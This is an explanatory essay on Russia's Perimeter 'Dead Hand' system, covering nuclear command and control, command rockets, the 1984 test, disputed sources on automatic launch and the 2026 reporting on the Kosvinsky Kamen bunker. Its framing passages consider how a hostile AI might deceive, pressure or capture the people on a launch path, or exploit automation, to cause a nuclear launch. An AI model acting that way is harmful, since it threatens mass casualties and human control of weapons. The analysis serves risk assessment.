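# Russia's Perimeter system and automated nuclear retaliation: would automation make it easier for a hostile AI to cause a launch?

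## Nuclear retaliation and the problem of a destroyed leadership

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deliver a nuclear launch order after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces, and Russia still keeps it in service. It is popularly called the Dead Hand, though many writers use that name for everything Russia has in place for retaliating without its leaders. Accounts differ on whether a person must give Perimeter's last order or the system can fire by itself. Some American writers have proposed that the United States automate its own retaliation. A newer question is whether automating part of the decision would make it easier for a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends against the people it should serve, to cause a nuclear launch.

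### Deterrence and decapitation

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. According to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), it depends on a credible guarantee that the country's nuclear forces can strike under any circumstances. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers, partly so that some will survive any first strike, but the surviving weapons are of no use if nobody can order their launch.

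That order travels through command and control, the system of people, procedures and communications by which a state decides on nuclear use and passes the decision to its weapons. Cortino and Murphy describe the American system as working under an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. The two demands conflict. A state can make unauthorised use less likely by letting very few people give the order and locking the weapons until a code arrives, but then the whole arsenal depends on those few people.

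In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch and does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, according to a Congressional Research Service primer. The Soviet system was also highly centralised. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on Russian nuclear forces by the analyst Pavel Podvig and colleagues, explains that only the supreme commander, the head of state acting as commander of the armed forces, could issue the "preliminary command" that readied the launch system. No launch order was likely to get through without it. According to the same chapter, the defence minister would take part in any first strike, so the Soviet leader did not have quite the sole authority that an American president has.

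A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill or cut off a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. In 1981 the political scientist John Steinbruner said such a strike was probably "the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war". Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, uses this line in arguing that the United States should worry about decapitation again. Decapitation is attractive partly because the main command centres are few and their locations well known, whereas disarming a large nuclear power requires hitting hundreds of silos and finding submarines at sea. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, pointed out that a small missile force might be enough to destroy the command centres.

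The fear of decapitation can be dangerous even if no one ever attempts such a strike, because a government that doubts it could order a launch after the first explosions has a reason to give the order early.

### How much time, and when to fire

According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending out the order must all happen within that time. Some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that in some high-threat situations the military briefing might shrink to 30 seconds, with six minutes or less for the decision. Bruce Blair, a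 former American missile launch officer, spent much of his career arguing that such deadlines increase the risk of a launch on a false alarm.

How much the deadline matters depends on when a state plans to retaliate. Soviet planners had a name for each of the three possibilities.

| Timing | Soviet term | When the missiles leave | What has to hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* ("meeting strike") | After sensors detect enemy missiles, before any has landed | The sensors, and a very quick decision |
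| Launch under attack | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* ("answering-meeting strike") | After the first warheads have exploded, while others are still on their way | Missiles and communications, during the explosions |
| Ride-out retaliation | *otvetnyy udar* ("answering strike") | After the attack is over | Enough weapons, and someone or something to give the order |

The Soviet terms are easy to get wrong, and Podvig has said that his own book did so. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s and taken part in many decisions on missile modernisation and arms control, corrected him in handwritten comments in a copy of the book. The book used American vocabulary, so its chapter on operations treats "launch-on-warning" as the main Soviet option. Khromov objected that an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* comes later, when some warheads have already reached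 their targets and commanders know for certain from the explosions that an attack has begun. In a second note, he wrote that the order for such a strike can be given only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.

According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Its primary option was ride-out retaliation, which demanded less of the forces and gave the leaders more time. Launch under attack was added later, through a programme in the early 1980s to build missiles that could fly through the effects of nearby nuclear blasts. Khromov said this programme cost about as much as the hardened silos of a decade earlier. Having both options was meant to leave an attacker less sure of the result.

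Podvig explains Moscow's heavy spending on early warning, the satellites and radars that detect missiles in flight, as a way to gain time for preparation. Soviet leaders could not count on two different kinds of sensor detecting an attack soon enough for them to decide before impact. But they could use those minutes to issue the preliminary command, which readied the forces and, under set conditions, let others give the launch order. Nothing irreversible had to happen until bombs went off. Podvig infers that an early-warning alert would not have produced a launch by itself, and that the system could probably have handled the accidental launch of a few enemy missiles without retaliating.

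This account deserves some caution because it comes from one insider, through one analyst. Podvig has found nothing in the Kataev papers, a collection of Soviet defence documents, that contradicts what Khromov told him. But in the chapter that Khromov annotated, the supreme commander can order a launch once the early-warning system has reported an attack, and there is no mention of waiting for explosions. Both accounts could be true if the rules changed over time or if practice was stricter than the equipment required, but that is a guess. Podvig says he is unsure about Russia's policy today. Vladimir Putin has described a scenario that looks like launch on warning, but Podvig doubts that the principles have changed, because better sensors do not change how close the submarines are to Russia.

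American usage is looser, which can mislead people who read both literatures. General Lee Butler, a former head of the American strategic forces whom Blair quotes, described a system that drove the president toward "launch under attack", by which he meant a launch before the first enemy warhead arrived. In Khromov's scheme, that is launch on warning.

### Three answers to decapitation

Regardless of when a state plans to retaliate, it still has to decide who gives the order if its leaders are dead. It can try to keep them alive, give others the authority in advance, or let machines act.

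Governments try to preserve their leadership through a nuclear attack with shelters, successors and mobile command posts. In 1982 Ronald Reagan approved a plan that grouped cabinet secretaries with experienced officials and sent several such teams to secret locations in a crisis, so that at least one potential president would survive. Both superpowers also turned to reserve command posts, which are protected or mobile centres that can take over if the main ones are lost. The United States has aircraft that serve as flying command centres. The Soviet Union planned airborne and rail-mobile posts for times of crisis and began digging a very deep one under Yamantau, a mountain in the Urals.

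All of this works best when there is time to move people, and a surprise attack allows very little. The survivors also need to be able to communicate with the forces. Edelman recounts an exercise under Jimmy Carter in which Harold Brown, then defence secretary, could not get all the regional commanders and service chiefs onto one secure call, even though no attack had damaged the telephone lines.

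If commanders already have the authority to retaliate, they can still do so after the president is killed. Dwight Eisenhower gave commanders this authority in the 1950s, and *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions that put it into effect. If the Soviet Union launched missiles at American territory and nobody could reach the president, a handful of top commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority until they could reach him or a successor. The instructions also allowed them to respond with nuclear weapons to a major assault on American forces abroad, even a conventional one.

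Eisenhower worried about how commanders might use this authority. He tightened the wording of the drafts himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in 1958 he thought that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven people to read the text. Later presidents continued the practice through Reagan, according to Blair, and Washington rolled it back at the end of the Cold War because it weakened civilian control. The secrecy also limited deterrence, since the existence of the instructions became public only in the early 1980s and an attacker who does not know that commanders can act alone has no reason to fear it.

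In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019), the political scientist Vipin Narang describes a choice between forces that fail safe, which do nothing if they lose contact with central command, and forces that fail deadly, which can still fire. He argues that every nuclear state eventually hands over the physical ability to launch, whatever its rules on authority, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. Going by public descriptions, he places this handover very late in a war for China and early in a crisis for Pakistan. British submarines carry everything the crew needs for a launch even in peacetime. The Soviet preliminary command, which let others give the launch order under certain conditions, is consistent with his argument.

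Automation goes a step beyond delegation, with sensors and computers checking whether the agreed conditions hold and sending the launch order if they do. The chapter in Podvig's book reports that Perimeter's original plan included this feature, but that the feature was probably never deployed, partly out of concern that people might be unable to stop the process once it had started.

### Semi-automatic and automatic

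A machine can handle most of a decision and still leave the final action to a person. Public defibrillators, which restart a heart with an electric shock, come in semi-automatic and fully automatic versions. A semi-automatic one analyses the heart rhythm and, if the patient needs a shock, prompts the operator to press a button. A fully automatic one tells everybody to step back and then gives the shock itself. The British Heart Foundation's *Choosing a defibrillator* favours the semi-automatic kind for crowded or wet places, where the operator may want to check that nobody is in the way and that the patient is somewhere safe.

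In both kinds of defibrillator, the machine decides whether the heart needs a shock, according to the ambulance charity St John. The person with the button knows the surroundings and can choose not to press it, but doesn't make a second medical judgement. Even the fully automatic kind needs someone to fetch it, open it and attach the pads.

The same distinctions apply to nuclear retaliation. In semi-automatic mode, machines check the conditions and a person gives the final order. In automatic mode, once someone has switched the system on and its conditions are met, it launches without further human action. A human may still decide to switch it on, perhaps the supreme commander during a crisis, hours before the launch.

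Russian makes a related distinction that is easily lost in English translation. *ГОСТ 34.003-90* (1990), the Soviet state standard of terms for automated information systems, defines an *avtomatizirovannyy* ("automated") process as one that people and machines carry out together, and an *avtomaticheskiy* ("automatic") process as one that runs without human participation. A Russian officer who follows the standard and calls a launch system *avtomatizirovannaya* therefore means that people take part in it, and translating the word as "automatic" reverses his meaning. The word alone does not show what those people do. It would fit a system in which an officer gives the final order, and perhaps also one in which officers only pass along reports.

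The launch path is the full set of conditions that must hold before missiles fire under a given arrangement. Where people make decisions on that path matters a good deal for a hostile AI that wants a launch. Their consent is one of the conditions, so the AI would have to deceive, pressure or capture them (capture here means lasting control of a weapon or of those who command it). If a machine checks the conditions and then fires, the final step requires nobody's consent, and a hostile AI would no longer have to deceive, pressure or capture anyone to get it.

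## How Perimeter is reported to work

Most of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from Bruce Blair and Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who spent 30 years in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces and on the General Staff. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the chapter in Podvig's 2001 book, describes a Russian launch from the first warning to the last missile. But in a note to the chapter, Podvig and his colleagues warn that there is almost no information about the Russian command and control system. They relied on a few unclassified publications, chiefly a 1995 book by Blair and some writing by Yarynich.

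The published accounts may be relying on the same two men, so their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Official sources add little. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that information about Perimeter comes from rumours, mostly in Western media. He does cite one plain confirmation from 2011, when General Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was still on duty.

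### The warning and the preliminary command

Soviet planners assumed that a serious crisis would come before any nuclear attack. By then, the forces would be on high alert, with mobile launchers dispersed, submarines out of port, bombers loaded and the supreme commander at a command centre. A surprise attack would leave no time for these preparations, so the response would depend on the warning system.

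The first step is mostly automated. Satellites detect missile launches, and the early-warning command centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the main command posts of the air defence forces and the General Staff. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, duty officers at those posts would probably have to confirm the signal, but if the satellites reported more than a certain number of indications, it might go to the top of the system automatically. Radars must then also detect the missiles. When a launch is from an area the satellites do not watch, radar data alone are enough, though the criteria are somewhat stricter and the tracking takes longer.

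Ryabikhin describes a warning system that leaves people even less to do. The original plan for the satellites included a visual channel so that an operator could evaluate the picture alongside the computer. The designers later dropped it, arguing that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept checking and improving it, whereas an operator had less training and his performance depended on his emotional state. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's chapter, in which duty officers study satellite imagery, unless those officers sat at a different level of the system.

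The signal also activates Kazbek, the communications system that connects the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Its portable terminal, Cheget, is the Russian "nuclear briefcase". Other terminals, called Krokus, show senior officers the size of the attack and where the warheads will probably land. The supreme commander hears recommendations from the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, then decides whether to issue the preliminary command.

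The preliminary command connects all the links of the command system so that they can carry the launch order and the weapon release codes, but it does not fire anything. Podvig adds on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that it presumably removes some safety locks. As he understands it, even a Soviet leader who wanted to launch at once could not have skipped this stage.

Normally the supreme commander would wait for the warning system to detect an attack before issuing the preliminary command. If the forces were already on high alert, he could issue it earlier, based only on his judgment of the crisis.

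Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, retells an incident from a book by Yarynich in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Podvig's chapter states that only the supreme commander could issue the command. That may have been the rule, but a lower command centre could evidently transmit something that an entire division took for a real command.

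If the leaders survive and choose to retaliate, the order can travel by the ordinary route. The supreme commander sends it through Kazbek to the General Staff's central command post, which passes it down the chain of command with a code that proves it is genuine and the codes that release the weapons. Ryabikhin writes that permission requires a code from at least two of the three briefcases. According to the chapter, the supreme commander also cannot order a launch unless the "missile attack" signal is present. In a Russian first strike there would be no attack to detect, so the supreme commander and the defence minister would have to order officers at the central command post to generate the signal by hand.

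### Retaliating without the leaders

Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, matters when the ordinary route for launch orders has failed. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a command centre can order a launch without the supreme commander only when three conditions hold.

- The equipment of the command system has confirmed that there is no contact with the supreme commander.
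- A detection system, which apparently uses seismic and other sensors, has recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.
- The supreme commander has already authorised this kind of retaliation, most probably when he issued the preliminary command.

The central command centre or a reserve command post can then launch the missiles with its own codes.

Machines determine whether contact is lost and bombs have gone off, but a human decides whether to give the authorisation. Without it, no sensor reading can produce a valid order, so an earthquake during a peacetime communications failure should be harmless. Once the supreme commander has given it, a false reading becomes much more dangerous, because the only remaining safeguards are the other sensors and whoever is in the command centre.

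The command centre has its own codes, so the briefcase is not the only source of them. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* opinion article, Blair (1993) wrote that the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack.

In his 2026 account, Podvig states the conditions a little more loosely. Command centres could act if they had lost communication with the leadership and received positive confirmation of an attack, "such as" nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. Gennady Khromov, the Soviet insider who corrected Podvig's book, treated explosions as necessary. The looser wording would matter a great deal if it meant that radar tracks could count as confirmation, but it comes from a brief recap and probably doesn't mean Podvig has changed his view.

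One of the reserve command posts is a bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Sources disagree about whether an officer must always give the final order, but according to Podvig's chapter, an officer does.

### The command rockets

Perimeter uses command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, to relay a surviving command post's order when the lines to the missiles are gone. When Perimeter's own command post receives the order, the rockets take off and broadcast it, with the release codes, over the missile fields. They transmit continuously for 20 to 50 minutes according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, while Blair gives a flight time of 30 minutes.

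According to Blair, a radio station south of Moscow sends the launch instructions through a buried low-frequency antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets record the instructions and launch themselves. In 1993 some of the rockets were in silos built for the SS-17, a Soviet intercontinental missile, and others were on the mobile launchers of the newer SS-25.

Silo missiles that have survived the attack respond directly to the broadcast, without the crew at the regimental command post, who would normally carry out the launch procedures and may already be dead. Blair writes that the truck-mounted missiles would also fire automatically. Podvig suggests in his chapter that submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal, either directly or through relay stations. In 2026 he wrote that later versions of the system could reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers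 as well as silos.

Missile crews can refuse an order or notice that something is wrong with it, as most of the divisions did when they received the mistaken preliminary command. The command rockets bypass these crews. Once the rockets have taken off with valid codes, the silo missiles can fire without anyone else's agreement, so the order to launch the command rockets is the last point on this path where human judgement can affect the outcome.

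A person at a distant command post could still make the decision to launch. In 2006 a reader of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces quoted to Podvig a passage in which Blair described radio stations launching almost the whole missile force "without human intervention". Podvig replied that Blair had mixed up different aspects of the problem. As he understood it, individual missiles could leave their silos or garages without local crews, but this had little or nothing to do with an automatic response to an attack.

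### Yarynich's four checks

In 2009 Yarynich described the system to a journalist from *Wired*. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) turned his description into a series of if/then checks, which is probably the best-known account of Perimeter.

1. If a high official has switched the system on, it monitors seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion.
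2. If a nuclear weapon seems to have hit Soviet soil, it checks for a working link to the war room of the General Staff.
3. If a link remains, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because officials who can order a counterattack are presumably alive.
4. If the line is dead, it hands launch authority to whoever is on duty in its bunker.

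The person on duty then decides whether to launch. Thompson does not say what happens if the link survives and the explosions continue, but presumably the officers at the other end would be expected to act for themselves.

These checks resemble the conditions in Podvig's chapter, but the details differ, and Blair's version of 1993 differs from both.

| | *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* | Thompson, from Yarynich | Blair |
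|---|---|---|---|
| Who enables it | The supreme commander | A high official | The General Staff |
| When | Normally after warning of an attack, earlier on high alert | In a crisis | In a nuclear crisis |
| Contact lost with | The supreme commander | The General Staff | The General Staff |
| Waiting time | None given | 15 minutes to an hour | None given |
| Who can then act | The central or a reserve command centre | Whoever is on duty in the bunker | A small team at a radio station, for mechanical steps only |

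In Thompson's article, the official switches on Perimeter itself, which has been lying semi-dormant. In Podvig's chapter, the preliminary command prepares the whole command system to carry a launch order. Thompson describes Soviet leaders turning on a monitoring system after an ambiguous radar signal, which they could have done without much consequence. Readying all of the country's missile forces is a more serious step. Both descriptions could be right if there were two separate switches, and Podvig's chapter does mention that a commander could activate Perimeter before anyone had detected an attack.

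The waiting time in Yarynich's version has the opposite effect from the timer in the original plan for Perimeter. In Yarynich's version, the system shuts down after a quiet period with the link intact. Under the original plan, the command rockets would launch if someone had activated the system and no order to stop arrived within a set period. Podvig's chapter reports that this plan was rejected. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an unsigned web article, presents versions of both as ways the system might work.

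Podvig's chapter names the institution that receives launch authority, while Thompson describes who might be there, such as a minister sent in during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy. They also differ on when the decision to delegate is made. In the chapter, the supreme commander gives permission in advance, and it takes effect when the conditions are met. Thompson writes as though the machine itself transfers the authority. Under either description, the officers could legitimately launch only after the conditions were met.

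The accounts in the row on lost contact may differ because the system responds differently depending on who is out of contact. If only the supreme commander is, the General Staff can still act for him, which would explain why Podvig's chapter lists the central command centre among those allowed to launch. If the General Staff is out of contact too, only the reserve posts remain. Podvig's chapter may be describing both cases, while Yarynich and Blair describe only the second, but the three accounts don't contain enough detail to confirm this.

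### Origins and the test of 13 November 1984

Blair dates the scheme to the 1970s, when Soviet designers wanted to prevent a sudden strike from paralysing their arsenal. Military Review dates the government decree that ordered the command rocket to 30 August 1974, and the first successful flight, which carried a stand-in for the transmitter, to 26 December 1979. The decree's number is the only reference to a document in the article that a reader could check, and some of the later paragraphs retell Blair and *Wired*, so the dates are only a rough guide.

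The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles that the Soviet Union launched 40 minutes apart, which at first seemed ordinary. Blair later reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally keeps to itself, and it allowed the station to operate autonomously. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket was a converted SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile. It flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan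 and relayed the order from space. One of the SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet intercontinental missiles, flew from its silo to the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Blair explains that in a real crisis, the station would also have used electronic devices to detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. A small team would have carried out some mechanical procedures, and everything else would have been automated. But he does not say that the exercise simulated explosions or a loss of contact. The test is good evidence that a rocket could relay an order and fire a silo missile by remote control, but much weaker evidence about the sensors. American intelligence independently observed only the two missile launches, and the connection between them comes from the interviews.

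Blair says a command rocket flies for about half an hour, but the launches were 40 minutes apart, and he does not explain the difference. The SS-18 may have waited after receiving its order, or the figures may be rough. Military Review describes the same kind of test in the same month but names a different rocket, the silo-based 15A11. In both accounts, an SS-18 lands in Kamchatka.

Thompson says Perimeter came online in 1985, and *Military Review* specifies January of that year. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian Defence Ministry's website, gives 1986. The later date might refer to formal acceptance into service after a period on duty, but he does not say so.

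### One channel among several

Podvig has argued for two decades that it is misleading to describe Perimeter, as Blair's account seems to, as a single machine that senses an attack, writes an order and delivers it. In 2006, on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website, he called Perimeter "just a communication system" that uses rockets to reach individual silos when land lines and other links have failed. In 2026 he described it as one of many systems for delivering the launch order.

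If Podvig is right, the conditions for acting without the leaders apply to the Russian command system as a whole. A reserve command post that met those conditions could send its order over any channel still working, including satellite links, airborne relay stations and ordinary radio. The command rockets are a backup in case all of these fail. They could also carry an order from a living supreme commander whose normal lines had been cut. Dismantling every command rocket would make retaliation less certain, but the rules that let a reserve post launch on its own authority would still be in force.

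Ryabikhin writes that the fifth generation of the missile forces' computerised command system, whose first elements Russia planned to introduce after 2016, would allow combat orders to go straight to the launchers. Russia could then leave the crews out of an ordinary launch too, with its leadership intact and no command rocket in the air.

Ryabikhin gives Perimeter a larger role than Podvig does. He calls it a duplicate command and control system for all the nuclear forces, and repeats an unconfirmed claim that its central component uses artificial intelligence software. *Military Review* makes the same claim and suggests that the software is a very complex "expert system", a program that applies rules written by human specialists. Neither source identifies anyone who has seen the software. The checks that Yarynich described would not need such software, since they consist of a few sensor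 thresholds, a test of the communication lines and a clock.

### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets more than two decades before Perimeter entered service. The Federation of American Scientists page *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* (1998) traces the programme from September 1961, when Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, asked for a rocket that could connect its command posts with the launch control centres where missile crews worked. The first test launch came in May 1962, and by July 1963 small Blue Scout Junior rockets were on duty at three sites in Nebraska. In October 1967 the system moved to Minuteman II missiles at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri.

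Each Minuteman missile in the U.S. Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) carried two powerful radio transmitters in place of its warhead and flew very high so that its signal covered as much ground as possible. It could broadcast a pre-recorded attack order for up to 30 minutes to bombers in flight and ground-based forces within its line of sight, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*. The museum lists six such missiles in 1967 and up to 12 by the mid-1980s, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* lists ten at the start. The Air Force retired the system in 1991, after secure communications satellites had made it unnecessary.

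The American rockets had much in common with Perimeter's. But nothing in the American system monitored for nuclear explosions or checked whether the president could still be reached, and commanders decided when to use it. Thompson writes that the United States developed seismic and radiation sensors to monitor the world for nuclear explosions but never combined them with the rockets into a system for automatic retaliation, because it feared accidents. The American link also ended at the launch control centres, so missile crews still had to act on the message, whereas Perimeter's signal could launch a silo missile without any action by a crew.

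Throughout the Cold War, the United States kept aircraft aloft whose crews had the equipment and authority to order retaliation. Blair called this America's own version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more officers holding launch authority. The conditions for retaliation were similar to the Soviet ones, a loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear detonations on home soil. But American commanders had to judge for themselves whether those conditions had been met, while the Soviet Union used sensors.

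## Whether a person must give Perimeter's last order

Accounts of Perimeter disagree most sharply about its last step, partly because they address different questions. One is whether the equipment can launch missiles with no further human act once someone has switched it on. Another is whether Russia plans to use it that way, and a third is who has the authority to choose. A general who knows that the equipment has an automatic mode may know nothing about the plans for using it, and a plan from 1985 is weak evidence about the equipment in 2026.

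The evidence varies in quality too. One Soviet government document bears directly on the question. Several people who worked on the system have described it to Western writers or in published recollections, some in detail. Outside analysts have drawn inferences from the document and these accounts, and the press has mostly repeated their inferences, often without the qualifications.

### Blair and Yarynich

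Blair made the strongest claim that launch could be automatic. In 1993 he wrote that the Soviet system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if an attack killed or incapacitated the top commanders. In his account, the system itself composes and transmits the launch order.

Blair adds two qualifications in the same article. The General Staff must first activate the apparatus, and a small team must be present for "certain mechanical procedures", which he does not describe. If one of these procedures is turning a key that is required to send the order, the team can prevent a launch by doing nothing, and the system is semi-automatic. If the team only keeps the equipment running, the system is automatic. Blair was arguing that both countries should take their missiles off alert, and the difference hardly mattered to that argument. He does not name the Russians he interviewed or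 list the "key details" that American officials corroborated.

Yarynich made a much clearer statement on the record. In 2009 he told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch". Before 1985, he said, Soviet designers produced several systems that could have counterattacked without human involvement, and the high command rejected all of them. He had helped build Perimeter, so this is first-hand testimony about the 1980s. It is much weaker evidence about the present, because Russia kept upgrading the system and Yarynich was not certain whether the last step still involved a button or had become a key or some other switch.

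Thompson's article is not quite consistent either. Near the beginning, he paraphrases Yarynich as saying that Perimeter was meant to guarantee an "automatic" Soviet response. Yarynich insists on human involvement only near the end, so a reader who stopped after the first page would believe the opposite of what he said.

In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), Mikhail Khodorkovsky names Yarynich as Blair's source. Khodorkovsky is the exiled Russian businessman who founded the Dossier Center, one of the groups behind the 2026 investigation of the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen. He writes that Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post kept the final decision. If Khodorkovsky is right, the best-known claim of automatic launch and the best-known denial both came from Yarynich, and Blair probably overstated what he had heard. But Blair referred to several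 Russians, so Yarynich may not have been his only source.

Blair's later wording is easier to reconcile with Yarynich's account. In a passage that a reader quoted to Podvig on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website in 2006, radio stations near Moscow use "remote control" to launch the command rockets, which then launch the missiles without human intervention. Remote control normally involves a human operator, so on this reading only the steps after the command rockets receive their order run without people, and hardly anyone disputes that part. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) also leaves the last step to officers in a bunker, but it is not a wholly independent check because Hoffman interviewed Yarynich at length.

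Two more people, the former space official Alexander Zheleznyakov and the defence adviser Vitali Tsygichko, confirmed to Thompson that Perimeter existed, but he does not report either of them saying who gives the final order. Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official of the Strategic Rocket Forces, showed Thompson out of the room almost as soon as he raised the subject.

Tsygichko and Dvorkin had also both spoken to American researchers in the early 1990s. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, collects interviews with Soviet planners and officers, conducted for the American defence department. Its opening remarks describe the limits of this testimony. Many subjects disliked tape recorders, especially in 1989 and 1990, when several were not convinced that the Cold War had ended. So only some records are transcripts, while others rest on notes or are summaries that the interviewer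 wrote from memory shortly afterwards. The interviewers tried to question people away from their colleagues, so that nobody would change an answer because colleagues were listening, but they did not always manage it. They interviewed the best-informed subjects several times over three or four years.

The interviewers often spoke Russian with their subjects and wrote up the results in English, so an officer's *avtomatizirovannyy* ("automated", with people taking part) could easily have become "automatic". On this question, a summary from notes should therefore count for less than a transcript, and for much less than a document in Russian.

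### Belyakov's complaint of 1985

The document is a 1985 paper from inside the Communist Party's Central Committee, and Podvig published a copy in 2006. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department responsible for the military industry, discussed ways to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that a proposal he considered extremely important, both militarily and politically, had not received enough attention. In Podvig's translation, the proposal was to create "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top levels of command would activate in a crisis. Belyakov added in parentheses "with a notification to the adversary".

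Podvig concluded that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system, and that people often mistake Perimeter for it.

This is the best evidence on the Soviet period, because Belyakov was writing for colleagues at the time and had no foreign reader to impress. It shows that a proposal for automatic retaliation existed, that a senior party official supported it, and that the leadership had not adopted it when he wrote. Perimeter is said to have entered service in January of the same year, and Belyakov almost certainly knew about it, since the industry he supervised built it. Yet he described a fully automated system as something still to be created, so he evidently did not think Perimeter was one.

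This is still one complaint from one year, and Soviet leaders could have followed Belyakov's advice in 1986. He also does not describe what the crew of a command post did, or whether their equipment could have worked without them. He was a party official concerned with the arms industry, not one of the officers who wrote the operating rules.

His parenthesis gives a weak clue about whether the leadership later adopted the plan. If it had adopted the plan as he described it, Moscow would have warned Washington, and nobody seems to have done so. George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of such a system. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet side in arms negotiations when Perimeter was being built, said his government had never told him about it. The leadership could still have adopted the plan and kept it secret.

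Belyakov's paper also gave Podvig's position firmer support than it had in his book, because the paper came from neither Blair nor Yarynich. The book's 2001 chapter, in which a person orders the command rockets to launch, had relied heavily on them.

### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

The argument about Soviet practice had changed little for years before September 2026, when The Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of the reserve command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The site is officially designated Object 1335 and code-named Grot ("grotto").

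Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) explains how its journalists obtained the material. Over many months in 2024, they copied more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database, using scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, while the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. Thousands of the orders were for Object 1335. NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to 'Dead Hand' nuclear command system* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian news outlet, gives the totals for the period from 2018 to August 2024:

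- at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, about three times the weight of the Eiffel Tower's framework
- at least 56,500 tonnes of cement
- 170 kilometres of steel pipe and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable
- 14,000 lamps, 21 electrical substations and 182 ventilation units

Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that this much cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. Another news account gives the figure in square metres, but only cubic metres fit the tonnage. The orders probably understate the project, as Danwatch says. They include only 13,000 tonnes of sand and crushed stone, but concrete normally needs several times as much sand and stone as cement, so the builders must have got the rest elsewhere, perhaps from the rock they were digging out.

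The Dossier Center found at least 24 underground spaces in the construction records, and a straight-line distance of about 2.5 kilometres between the main entrance and the emergency exits. A former soldier from the unit that guards the mountain said people could travel through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images show heavy excavation and what appear to be six new entrances. In 2019 the site received refrigeration equipment with a capacity of about five megawatts, which suggests that a large amount of electronics runs underground.

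These records are good evidence that Russia has spent heavily on a command post meant to survive a nuclear attack, but they do not show how anyone inside would give an order. The most relevant document describes the site as designed for control, communications and security systems, with permanent facilities for personnel on combat duty. People are therefore meant to be there, but the description fits both a crew that makes the final decision and one that only looks after the machines.

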